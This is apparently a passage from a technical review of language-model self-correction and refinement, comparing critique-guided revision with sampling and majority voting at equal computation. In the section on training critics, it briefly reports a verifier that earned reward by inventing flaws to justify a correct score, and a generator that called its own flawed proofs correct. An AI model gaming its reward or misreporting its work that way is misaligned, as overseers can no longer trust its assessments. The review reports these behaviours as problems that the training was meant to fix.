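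Training the model to start over after rejecting a draft had uneven results. Cheng and colleagues trained GPT-OSS-20B on 80,000 examples, half with correct drafts and half with wrong ones. Its accuracy after a wrong draft rose from 17.5 to 40.6 per cent on AIME 2024 problems, but only from 18.8 to 20.7 per cent on AIME 2025. The trained model also made less use of correct drafts.

### Do stronger models make errors that are harder to correct?

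*Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (Li, 2026) reports that the strongest of three models corrected the smallest share of its errors, which Li calls the accuracy-correction paradox. The models answered 500 of the more complex GSM8K problems, then tried to correct their wrong answers without outside feedback.

| Model | Accuracy (%) | Errors | Corrected | Repair rate, with 95% interval (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
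| DeepSeek-Chat | 94.0 | 30 | 5 | 16.7 (6–35) |
| GPT-3.5 | 66.4 | 168 | 45 | 26.8 (20–34) |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 70.4 | 148 | 43 | 29.1 (22–37) |

Li's explanation is that a stronger model no longer makes the easy mistakes. Calculation errors made up 62 per cent of GPT-3.5's mistakes but only 22 per cent of DeepSeek's, which more often misread the problem or used faulty logic. A model rechecking its work can catch an arithmetic slip more easily than a misreading. This explanation is plausible, but the models classified their own errors and were poor at recognising them. Claude 3 Haiku identified only 10 per cent of its wrong solutions as wrong.

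The difference in repair rates is also weak evidence, because the intervals overlap and DeepSeek's rate is based on five corrections. Mistakes in the answer key could explain part of the difference. At the error rate Cobbe and colleagues estimated for GSM8K, a sample of this size could contain up to about ten faulty problems. A strong model's correct answers to those problems would be marked wrong, and no revision could repair them. If ten of DeepSeek's 30 errors were of this kind, its repair rate on the rest would be 25 per cent, close to GPT-3.5's.

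The results of Stav and colleagues show no consistent pattern either. On the open-answer questions of BBEH, a collection of hard reasoning tasks, Gemini Pro repaired about 9 per cent of its errors, the lowest rate of the five models. On the multiple-choice questions it repaired 25 per cent, the second-highest rate.

A more certain problem is that a stronger model's gain from revision is easier to cancel out. Li didn't measure how many right answers revision spoiled, but spoiling five of DeepSeek's 470 right answers (1.1 per cent) would cancel out its five repairs. GPT-3.5 could lose 13.6 per cent of its right answers before its gain disappeared.

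Li also let the models check and re-solve their wrong answers for up to three rounds. GPT-3.5 corrected 68 per cent of its errors and Claude 61 per cent. Since Claude recognised so few of its errors, most of the corrections probably came from repeated solving. A fair test would also apply the process to right answers, because it might spoil some of them.

### Why good feedback isn't always enough

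*Feedback Friction* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested how much refinement improves when the critiques are nearly perfect. The critic, GPT-4.1 mini, was given the correct answer and, where available, a full solution. It explained what was wrong, and a program masked the final answer if it appeared in the feedback. The generator had up to ten attempts, and only wrong answers went back for revision, so revision could not spoil a correct answer.

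Accuracy rose quickly over the first two to four attempts and then levelled off. Even the best models stayed below their estimated ceiling, which is the accuracy they would reach if they used all the feedback correctly. The gap was 15 to 25 per cent on AIME and 3 to 8 per cent on GPQA. When Claude 3.7 still failed after ten attempts, the usual reason was that it hadn't followed clear and accurate feedback. This explained 63 to 100 per cent of the remaining failures, depending on the task and on whether the model used extended thinking. OpenAI's o4-mini classified the failures, and human annotators agreed with it on 96 per cent of a sample.

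In Self-Refine, Madaan and colleagues found almost the opposite. Of 35 failed refinements of code and mathematics, 33 per cent failed because the critique located the error wrongly and 61 per cent because it suggested an unsuitable fix. Only 6 per cent failed because the generator misapplied good feedback. The two results are compatible because Self-Refine's self-written critiques were often wrong, while Jiang and colleagues removed most bad critiques, so the failures that remained were mostly the generator's. For an ordinary judge, improving the critique is still the first priority.

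Jiang and colleagues couldn't find the cause of the generators' resistance. The resistance didn't depend on the model's confidence in its first answer, its familiarity with the topic or the number of reasoning steps, and different models got stuck on different questions. Contextual drag is one possible cause, since the prompts included all the earlier wrong answers. A higher temperature alone hardly helped. Sampling 25 answers at each step and discarding those the model had already tried helped more, but it also gave the generator many more attempts.

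Newer models still often fail to correct their errors after feedback. *CCTU* (2026) tests whether models can call software tools while obeying complex constraints, and gives them detailed feedback on their mistakes. Claude Opus 4.6 corrected 65.36 per cent of its errors, every other model corrected less than 60 per cent, and o3 corrected only 18.57 per cent. Thinking mode raised some models' correction rates and lowered others', possibly because longer reasoning led some models to defend a wrong approach.

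### Better feedback or more attempts?

Any refinement loop gives the generator extra attempts, so a fair test of feedback must compare revision with useful critique to revision without it. Several experiments make this comparison.

Jiang and colleagues compared the detailed critiques with a message saying only that the answer was wrong. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) had a large and a small model improve flawed responses with and without a user's complaint. Madaan and colleagues compared revision based on specific critiques with revision without any critique, including on a task where ChatGPT had to reverse the sentiment of a text.

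The largest test is *RefineBench* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025), which has 1,000 problems from 11 fields, including law, mathematics and the humanities. Each problem comes with a checklist of about ten requirements, and a response passes only if GPT-4.1 judges that it meets all of them. In one version of the test, the model revises for up to five turns without guidance. In the other, it receives the requirements its last response failed to meet.

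| Generator and task | Revision without specific feedback | Revision with specific feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-4-Maverick, AIME 2024 | 46.7 | 73.3 |
| Llama-4-Maverick, GPQA | 85.9 | 96.5 |
| Large model, flawed responses | 70 | 89 |
| Small model, flawed responses | 26 | 53 |
| ChatGPT, code optimisation | 24.8 | 27.5 |
| ChatGPT, sentiment reversal | 0 | 43.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, RefineBench | 31.3 | 94.7 |
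| Llama-3.1-8B, RefineBench | 1.0 | 30.1 |

Specific feedback helped in every case, by 3 to 63 points. On GPQA, Llama-4-Maverick reached 85.9 per cent just by retrying whenever its answer was marked wrong, and detailed critiques added another 10.6 points. On AIME, they added 26.7 points, or eight of the 30 problems.

On RefineBench, unaided revision changed the scores of the 34 models by between −2.5 and +2.6 points. When told which requirements it had not met, Claude Opus 4.1 rose from 18.7 to 98.4 per cent. Scores with this feedback are an upper limit, because the feedback comes from the same checklist that GPT-4.1 uses for grading. The unaided models could also stop early, and usually did after three or four turns, so the number of attempts wasn't quite equal.

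Lee and colleagues then showed the models the whole checklist without revealing which requirements they had missed. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 75.8 per cent, so knowing the criteria accounted for about 44 points of the 63-point gap between unaided and guided revision, and learning which ones it had missed accounted for the other 19. A user who knows the criteria in advance should put them in the first prompt, as Huang and colleagues did in their concept task.

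When the feedback covered only half the requirements, models fixed the problems it identified but mostly failed to find the others. DeepSeek-R1's behaviour suggests one reason. Its reasoning became 69.7 per cent shorter after the first turn, and it mostly checked its existing answer for consistency instead of looking for a new approach.

A checklist that the model writes itself is much less reliable. Wan and colleagues tested a method in which the model writes yes-or-no questions about the task and revises whatever fails them. DeepSeek-R1's average score over five tasks fell from 69 to 45 per cent, and GPT-4o's from 34 to 32.

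### Feedback from running code

Running a program gives the generator information that it can't get by rereading its own work. Huang and colleagues recommend this kind of feedback and point to self-debugging, in which the generator revises its program using the results of running it. The loop can stop if the program passes every unit test, which prevents further revision from breaking a correct program. If the program fails, the error message can help locate the mistake, which should raise the repair rate.

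The benefit depends on the quality of the tests. The generator never revises a wrong program that passes them, and a faulty test can lead it to break a correct one. For tasks without tests, a judge can still use tools to check parts of an answer, as the trained 4B judge in *AgentV-RL* did with Python.

### Leaving right answers alone

The balance equation suggests that revising fewer right answers would also improve refinement. Zhang trained a classifier to decide from the first response whether revision was worthwhile. Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on BoolQ was 80.8 per cent without revision, 72.3 per cent when it revised every answer, and 86.0 per cent with the classifier. On another task, the classifier blocked useful revisions. Qwen3-Coder-30B stayed at 56.1 per cent with the classifier, whereas always revising would have raised it to 83.7. Zhang calls these results exploratory because the records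 don't show for every case that the test data were separate from the data used to build the classifier.

Training can also make the generator more careful. *REIN* (2026) describes a model trained to reflect on its draft and to abstain when its reasoning is unreliable. It repaired only 82 of 747 wrong drafts (11.0 per cent) but damaged 22 of 2,454 right ones (0.9 per cent), so accuracy rose from 76.7 to 78.5 per cent. With the same repair rate and a damage rate of 5 per cent, accuracy would have fallen by about 1.3 points.

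### Training the critic and the generator together

Training a critic to give accurate scores doesn't guarantee useful critiques. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) reports this problem with a verifier trained to assess mathematical proofs. Experts had scored a set of proofs as 0, 0.5 or 1, and the verifier earned more reward the closer its score was to theirs. It could therefore earn full reward on a flawed proof by giving the right score while inventing the flaws. A generator that followed such a critique would try to fix flaws that didn't exist.

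Shao and colleagues added a second model, the meta-verifier, to check whether the flaws the verifier reported were real and justified its score. They multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's rating. The average quality of the critiques, as rated by the meta-verifier, rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the accuracy of the scores stayed the same, so measuring accuracy alone would have missed the improvement. Rewarding a critic when the generator's next answer is better would be even more direct, but a critic trained that way could learn to give away the solution.

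Shao and colleagues then trained the generator to write a proof followed by an assessment of it. The proof's quality counted for 76 per cent of the reward, and the honesty and accuracy of the assessment for 24 per cent. Without this training, the generator tended to call its proofs correct even when the verifier easily found flaws. As the generator improved, its proofs became harder to check, and they used the difficult ones to train the verifier further. In the last two rounds, repeated checks by the models replaced human labelling.

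The trained generator's proofs for problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad shortlist improved as it revised them up to seven times. It stopped revising when it gave its own proof full marks. Part of the improvement could therefore come from recognising a good proof and stopping there, as in resampling until an answer passes a check, rather than from using the critique.

For the hardest problems, the system started with 64 proofs and wrote 64 critiques of each. In every round it took the 64 best proofs, paired each with eight critiques and wrote a revision for every pair. It stopped after 16 rounds or when a proof passed all 64 checks. Human experts judged that it solved five of the six problems from the 2025 Olympiad and gave it 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, a university competition where the best human score was 90.

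These scores are much stronger evidence that the whole system works than that its critiques help. A search that runs for all 16 rounds generates more than 8,000 proofs for a single problem, and Shao and colleagues don't compare it with generating as many independent proofs and using the same verifier to select one.

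## With equal computation, is it better to revise an answer or sample a new one?

On problems with a short final answer, sampling new answers and taking a majority vote usually does at least as well as revising old ones with equal computation. In several experiments that favoured revision, it received far more computation than sampling did. The case for revision is stronger when the feedback contains new information, or when a good early answer can guide the generator towards better ones.

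### What ten answers cost

Ten-candidate reranking and nine rounds of refinement both produce ten answers, but they use very different amounts of computation. The table compares them for a 100-token question, 500-token answers, and 300-token critiques or explained verdicts. It leaves out the instructions in the prompts and assumes that the refinement loop runs for all nine rounds, though most loops in JETTS stopped earlier.

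| Method | Generator calls | Judge calls | Tokens read and written | Longest chain of written tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten samples, majority vote | 10 | 0 | 6,000 | 500 |
| Ten samples, rated one at a time | 10 | 10 | 15,000 | 800 |
| Ten samples, every pair in both orders | 10 | 90 | 132,000 | 800 |
| Nine revisions, last version returned | 10 | 9 | 21,300 | 7,700 |
| Nine revisions, then every pair in both orders | 10 | 99 | 147,300 | 8,000 |

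The last column is a rough guide to waiting time. A model reads a prompt quickly because it processes many tokens at once, but it writes one token at a time. Ten samples can run in parallel, and so can 90 comparisons. But each revision depends on a critique, and each critique depends on the previous revision, so the user waits almost ten times as long for refinement as for reranking.

Nine revisions use as much computation as 35 samples with a majority vote, but much less than comparing every pair of ten samples. Whether revising or sampling uses more computation therefore depends mostly on the judging format. If the prompt also contains all the earlier versions and critiques, as in Self-Refine, the total for nine revisions rises from 21,300 to 50,100 tokens.

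A large judge changes the figures again. Bilal, Mohsin and colleagues (2026), in *Refining Over Resampling*, use a standard approximation for the number of arithmetic operations in one call:

$$C\approx 2P\,(T_{\text{read}}+T_{\text{written}})$$

Here $P$ is the number of parameters in the model, so processing a token takes almost nine times as much computation with a 70-billion-parameter judge as with an 8-billion-parameter generator. With these models, nine revisions take as much computation as 140 samples from the generator, and comparing every pair of ten samples takes as much as 1,800. The difference in price may be smaller, because providers usually charge more for output tokens than for input tokens, and most of a pairwise judge's tokens are input.

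### Eight refined answers against eight plain ones

*Refining Over Resampling*, published in August 2026, shows how much the choice of baseline matters. In its method, the generator samples eight solutions and refines each one over four rounds. In each round, it continues or rewrites the solution, criticises its own result and corrects it. A majority vote over the eight final versions selects the answer, without a judge.

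Bilal and colleagues tested four models on five mathematics benchmarks. The table gives each model's average accuracy in per cent. The reward model chose among eight unrefined samples.

| Generator | Greedy | Majority vote of 8 | Reward model, 8 samples | 8 refined answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 36.33 | 39.03 | 42.23 | 44.59 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 13.07 | 13.21 | 14.95 | 25.67 |
| Ministral-8B | 20.03 | 22.04 | 25.18 | 29.46 |
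| Llama-3.1-8B | 19.22 | 20.46 | 23.34 | 24.92 |

Refinement beat greedy decoding in 17 of the 20 combinations of model and benchmark, beat majority vote in 18 and beat the reward model in 14. But refinement made 8 + 8 × 4 × 3 = 104 calls to the generator, while majority vote made 8. Bilal and colleagues acknowledge that they matched the number of initial samples, not the total computation.

Their own analysis divides the gain in accuracy by the extra computation. Compared with majority vote, refinement gained 17.1 percentage points per additional 1,000 teraFLOPs (a teraFLOP is a trillion arithmetic operations) with Qwen2.5-1.5B, 3.4 with Ministral-8B, 2.1 with Qwen2.5-Math-7B and 1.4 with Llama-3.1-8B. These figures are positive whenever refinement is more accurate and uses more computation, so they don't show whether using the extra computation to draw more samples would have raised accuracy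 further.

By a rough calculation from the same data, going from one greedy answer to a vote over eight samples gained 5.8 points per 1,000 teraFLOPs with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, 9.7 with Llama and 21.5 with Ministral. For those three models, the first few samples gained more per teraFLOP than refinement did. Further samples would have gained less, but refinement also used far more computation than the vote. If eight samples take eight times as much computation as one greedy answer, refinement used about 6 times as much as the vote with Qwen2.5-Math-7B and 21 to 34 times as much with the other models.

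Qwen2.5-1.5B is the exception. It scored 58.0 per cent on MATH500 with refinement, compared with 29.4 per cent with majority vote. Without the critique step it still reached 55.6 per cent, so the critiques contributed little of the gain. Rewriting may have helped by fixing answers that the grading program couldn't read, though the published results don't show whether it did.

Four rounds may also have been more than necessary. On the 40 problems of AMC23, another mathematics competition, Ministral-8B scored 45.0 per cent with two rounds and 42.5 per cent with four. Four rounds used almost twice as many calls and solved one fewer problem.

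### The same question with equal computation

In October 2026, four of the same authors published a fairer test in *Adaptive Replay Refinement* (Bilal, Mohsin and colleagues, 2026). The test allowed every method a fixed number of arithmetic operations per question and counted all of them, including those used on prompts and discarded work.

The method starts with four samples. The generator revises each one using a fixed prompt to correct any errors or else copy the solution exactly. Because decoding is greedy and the prompt includes only the question and the current solution, once a revision leaves a solution unchanged, every later revision would too. The program then records that solution's answer as a vote and uses the free slot for a new sample. When the budget runs out, the program selects the majority answer. The method uses no judge or separate critique, and an unchanged solution may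 still be wrong.

The next table gives results, in per cent, for Qwen2.5-Math-7B at the largest budget in the main comparison. The middle column shows a variant that stops revising once a revision leaves the final answer unchanged, even if the wording changes.

| Benchmark | Revise until the text is unchanged | Revise until the answer is unchanged | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 84.0 | 84.6 | 84.0 |
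| AMC23 | 72.0 | 73.0 | 71.0 |
| AIME24 | 18.7 | 17.3 | 18.7 |
| OlympiadBench | 47.6 | 49.9 | 49.9 |
| AIME25 | 18.0 | 22.0 | 25.3 |
| GSM8K | 94.5 | 95.3 | 95.2 |

Refinement and majority vote performed equally well on MATH500, AMC23 and AIME24. Majority vote scored 2.3 points higher on OlympiadBench and 7.3 points higher on AIME25, although AIME25 has only 30 problems. On MATH500, the same amount of computation produced about 93 votes without revision or 15 with it.

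Refinement's advantage over majority vote in the August study has therefore disappeared. That study reported 79.0 per cent on MATH500 for a vote over eight samples from this model and 81.6 per cent for eight refined answers. In the October study, voting over many more samples reached 84 to 85 per cent. The prompts and token limits may differ, so the scores aren't strictly comparable, but they suggest that the August vote used too few samples.

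Even in the mixed method, most of the benefit came from new samples. Revising the first four solutions added at most 2.5 points, while the replacement samples added 3 to 6. Without the replacement samples, accuracy on MATH500 was 81.5 per cent instead of 84.6.

Revision can occasionally overturn a popular mistake. One MATH500 problem asks what kind of curve $(x/2-3)^2+y^2=10$ describes. The curve is an ellipse, but its equation looks like a circle's, and "circle" won the ordinary vote by 34 to 27. In one revised solution, the generator derived the equation of an ellipse but still called the curve a circle. The next revision kept the derivation and corrected the conclusion. After revision, "ellipse" won by 13 to 5.

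Refinement did worse with other models. On LiveBench's reasoning puzzles, majority vote beat it with all five models tested, by up to 20.4 points. With Qwen3.5-2B, refinement was 15 to 24 points behind on MATH500 and AMC23, because the revisions were very short and often contained only a final answer. Refinement won by 7.0 to 14.5 points in two tests with Gemma 4, but it mainly repaired formatting. Only 37 to 41 per cent of that model's samples had the answer in the required box, compared with at least 98 per cent after revision.

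The balance of repairs and damage largely predicted whether refinement beat majority vote. Refinement won by 1.3 points on average where repairs exceeded damage by more than 0.25 per cent of revisions, and lost by 8.7 points where damage exceeded repairs.

### Which method is faster?

Bilal and colleagues report that refinement needed only 41 to 61 per cent as many consecutive steps as majority vote. This seems to contradict the table above, in which refinement is the slow method.

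Part of the explanation is that the program can check copied text quickly. It treats the old solution as a guess at the revision and has the model check up to 32 tokens at a time, so confirming that a 512-token solution is unchanged takes 17 steps instead of 513. But once the revision differs from the old text, the model has to write the rest one token at a time, and on average the first change came about a third of the way through or earlier.

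The larger reason is that both methods had only four slots. Majority vote had to run about 97 samples through them, roughly 24 in a row per slot, even though the samples don't depend on one another. On one graphics processor and with a smaller budget, majority vote took a median of 176.5 seconds per question, compared with 78.5 for refinement. If all the samples had run at once, the vote would have needed at most 1,536 steps, the length limit for one answer, compared with 2,748 for refinement.

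The speed advantage applies to users whose hardware can run only a few answers at a time. With spare capacity, majority vote would finish sooner. When Bilal and colleagues instead limited both methods to 8,000 consecutive steps on MATH500, the two were equally accurate, and majority vote used less than half as much computation.

### Why a chain of answers explores less

In principle, a model that can see its earlier attempts has more information than one that starts afresh. In *Understanding Performance Gap Between Parallel and Sequential Sampling in Large Reasoning Models*, Gu, De and colleagues (April 2026) tested why this doesn't help more, using Gemini 2.5, Qwen3 and distilled DeepSeek-R1 models on AIME 2025 and 167 programming problems from LiveCodeBench.

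In parallel sampling, the model wrote up to eight independent solutions. The final answer was the majority vote in mathematics and the program that passed the most tests in programming. In sequential sampling, the model tried again after seeing either its last solution or all its earlier ones. Parallel sampling did better overall in both fields. In mathematics, simply asking the model to answer again worked better than asking it to find and fix problems in its previous answer.

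Parallel sampling may do better because it benefits from a vote, while a chain returns only its last answer. Gu and colleagues tested this by applying the same selection to the chains. This narrowed the gap in programming, where some chains had lost a correct early solution, but didn't help in mathematics. Even perfect selection left a gap, sometimes wider than before, because the chains contained fewer correct solutions to choose from.

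Longer prompts didn't explain the result either. When the prompt included up to 32,000 tokens of irrelevant code, Gemini 2.5 Flash solved 63.2 per cent of the programming problems per attempt, compared with 62.2 per cent without it.

The remaining explanation was a lack of exploration. On a standard measure of text similarity, where identical texts score 1, independent programs from Gemini 2.5 Flash averaged 0.877, while successive programs in a chain averaged 0.963. The model also spent much less time reasoning when given earlier solutions, and sometimes repeated them word for word. On one AIME problem, Qwen3-14B gave nearly the same faulty argument in its seventh and eighth solutions, answering 147 both times when the correct answer was 735.

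Better feedback closed most of the gap between revision and parallel sampling. When the model received error messages from the hidden tests, which a user wouldn't normally have, as well as the public ones, revision chains caught up for Gemini 2.5 Flash and the 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, but not for the 7-billion-parameter one.

Gu and colleagues matched the number of solutions, not the amount of computation. The models reasoned less in the sequential chains, so sequential sampling may have used less computation. More rounds might not have helped, though, because Gemini's programming score stayed flat when all its earlier solutions were in its context.

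Rance and colleagues found the same problem in much longer chains. They call a group of similar answers an attractor if the process rarely leaves it after entering. Across 27 combinations of method, model and benchmark, an average of 53.8 per cent of chains entered an attractor within the first four steps. Entering one is useful if its answers are correct, but often they weren't.

Their remedy is to pick one of three models at random before each call, because another model may not repeat the answer that one model keeps giving. This cut the share of chains that got stuck early by 21.2 percentage points. The chains also found a correct answer at some stage for 3.3 percentage points more of the problems than parallel sampling did with the same number of attempts.

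But the mixture was also more likely to abandon correct answers, and the strongest model alone had the best final accuracy. Rance and colleagues did better by gradually moving from the mixture to the strongest model. They tested this with recursive self-aggregation, which keeps 12 answers and generates each new one from a random few in the previous round. Accuracy rose by 2.2 points on olympiad problems and 2.3 on reasoning games.

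### When earlier answers should help

In *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally Can Be More Effective than Scaling Model Parameters*, Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024) popularized the idea that the best split of computation between new samples and revisions depends on the problem. They predicted each problem's difficulty and used the prediction, together with a trained verifier, to choose the split.

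Yu, Di and colleagues (2025), in *On the Limits of Test-Time Compute*, offer a theory of why a sequence can be better on hard problems. They imagine a language model as a mixture of several styles of answering, some much more likely than others to produce the best answer. An earlier answer in the prompt is evidence about which style to continue in:

$$\pi(a\mid x,h)=\sum_{\tau}\pi_\tau(a\mid x)\,P(\tau\mid x,h)$$

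Here $\pi_\tau(a\mid x)$ is the probability of answer $a$ to question $x$ in style $\tau$, and $h$ is the earlier answers in the prompt. Generating answers in sequence can shift the mix of styles towards the best style, while independent samples always use the original mix.

Suppose a model answers in a careful style 10 per cent of the time and a careless style the rest of the time. The careful style gives the best answer 10 per cent of the time and some other high-scoring answer 40 per cent of the time. For the careless style, those rates are 0.1 and 1 per cent. An independent sample is the best answer about 1.1 per cent of the time. If the prompt contains one of the other high-scoring answers, the careful style's share rises to about 82 per cent and the chance of the best answer rises to 8.2 per cent. With two such answers in the prompt, the chance of the best answer is 9.9 per cent, and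 it can't exceed the careful style's own rate of 10 per cent.

Reward-filtered sequential best-of-N scores each new answer with a reward model and adds it to the prompt only if the score is above a threshold. At the end, the program returns the highest-scoring answer. The generator receives the earlier answers as examples, without a critique. Most refinement loops, by contrast, put the latest answer in the prompt whether it is good or not.

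Let $M$ be the number of attempts that parallel sampling needs, $M_*$ the number it would need if the model always used the best style, and $\bar n$ the number needed to collect enough high-scoring examples. Yu and colleagues prove that if $M$ is larger than $\bar n$, their method needs roughly

$$n\approx M_*+\sqrt{\bar n\,(M-M_*)}$$

attempts, apart from logarithmic factors. With $M=10{,}000$, $M_*=100$ and $\bar n=200$, that is about 1,500. If $M$ is smaller than $\bar n$, the user would find the answer before collecting enough examples, and the method does no better than parallel sampling. The advantage is therefore limited to hard questions.

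The proof depends on strong assumptions. The training data must consist of questions followed by several answers, all in one style, and the model must have learned the resulting probabilities perfectly. Each question needs a single best answer with the highest possible reward. Every answer above the threshold must also be more probable in the best style than in any other, by at least a fixed factor. This last condition matters most when the judge is flawed. If a confident wrong answer scores highly, the program puts it in the prompt, which makes similar answers more likely. Yu and colleagues acknowledge this risk.

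In experiments with Qwen3-4B as the generator, the filtered method beat ordinary best-of-N selection at every difficulty level of MATH500 with a budget of 128 answers. Keeping recent answers without filtering them was slightly worse than independent sampling on the three easier levels but better on the two hardest. On GPQA, AMC and AIME 2025, the other methods gradually caught up as the budget grew. The budget is the number of answers generated, so it excludes the computation needed to process up to three earlier answers in each prompt.

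### Spending revisions selectively

A user can also sample several answers and revise only some of them. Zhang (2026), in *Budgeted Subset Refinement for Execution-Aware LLM Research Ideation*, tested this on research proposals, where no majority vote is possible. Qwen2.5-3B wrote 16 ideas on each of ten topics. The same model then judged the results on criteria such as a specific method, a baseline and a feasible plan. An idea counted as a success if it scored at least 6 and didn't closely resemble another.

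| Strategy | Successful ideas | Total tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Unrefined ideas | 0 | 60,700 |
| Reranking only | 0 | 77,400 |
| Refine all | 21.8 | 115,400 |
| Refine a random subset | 22.2 | 105,000 |
| Refine a varied subset | 23.7 | 105,200 |

The varied subset came from a rule that favours highly ranked ideas but penalises those similar to ideas already chosen. Refining this subset produced more successes than refining all 50 ideas, with 9 per cent fewer tokens. Refining a random subset did nearly as well, so refining 40 ideas instead of 50 accounted for much of the saving.

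Reranking failed completely because none of the raw ideas met the threshold. This result partly reflects the choice of threshold and a small model's ratings of its own work. Four judges from other model families gave the refined ideas an average of 6.9 out of 9 and the unrefined ones 5.3. They did not rate the varied subset higher than the other refined ideas. Zhang treats all these ratings as proxies, since nobody carried out the proposed research.

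Another option is to decide after each answer whether to continue. Jin, Tanno and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence-Guided Self-Refinement*, trained a small network to make this decision from the probabilities the generator assigns to its tokens. The network takes 16 numbers that summarise how confidence changes during a solution, and selects whether to accept the answer, have the reasoning checked, or have a different approach tried.

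Confidence alone is a poor test of correctness. In the two models Jin and colleagues examined, wrong solutions began with slightly higher confidence than correct ones, and correct solutions had higher confidence only towards the end. The network learned such patterns from solutions they had checked against known answers. When it accepted an answer with high confidence, the answer was right 92.6 per cent of the time.

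The CoRefine method averaged 2.7 refinement steps per problem and matched or beat a majority vote over 512 samples with about 190 times fewer tokens. Most users would save less, because they would draw far fewer than 512 samples. A more useful comparison would be with a vote over about three samples, which would use about as many tokens as CoRefine. Waiting time fell by at most 63 per cent, much less than token use, because the samples in a vote can run in parallel.

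A second version, CoRefine Tree, starts with several samples, typically four, and generates two revisions of each one that needs work. It stops when the network has accepted about half of the solutions, then takes a vote among those. It usually generates 4 to 12 solutions in total.

### Do these results apply to a language-model judge?

Few of these methods use a judge in the way that reranking and refinement in JETTS do.

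| Study | What guides the next attempt | What selects the answer |
|---|---|---|
| *Refining Over Resampling* | The generator's own critique | Majority vote |
| *Adaptive Replay Refinement* | A fixed revision prompt | Majority vote |
| Gu and colleagues | A request to retry, or test errors | Last answer, vote or tests |
| Yu and colleagues | High-scoring earlier answers | Reward model |
| Zhang | A refinement prompt | Rank and variety, before refinement |
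| Jin and colleagues | Token confidence | Confidence, with a vote in the tree version |

The finding about exploration should carry over, because it concerns the answers available and not the way a program selects among them.

Majority voting does well at equal computation, but it is less certain that reranking would too. Voting needs no more tokens once the answers are sampled, so the whole budget can go to sampling. In the example above, a judge as large as the generator that rates every answer separately raises the tokens used per candidate from 600 to 1,500, so a budget that covers 97 answers for a vote covers only 39 judged candidates. If the judge makes systematic errors, extra candidates may also help little or even make the result worse. Critiques use tokens too, and none of these experiments gives a separate judge the same total budget for critiques as for reranking.
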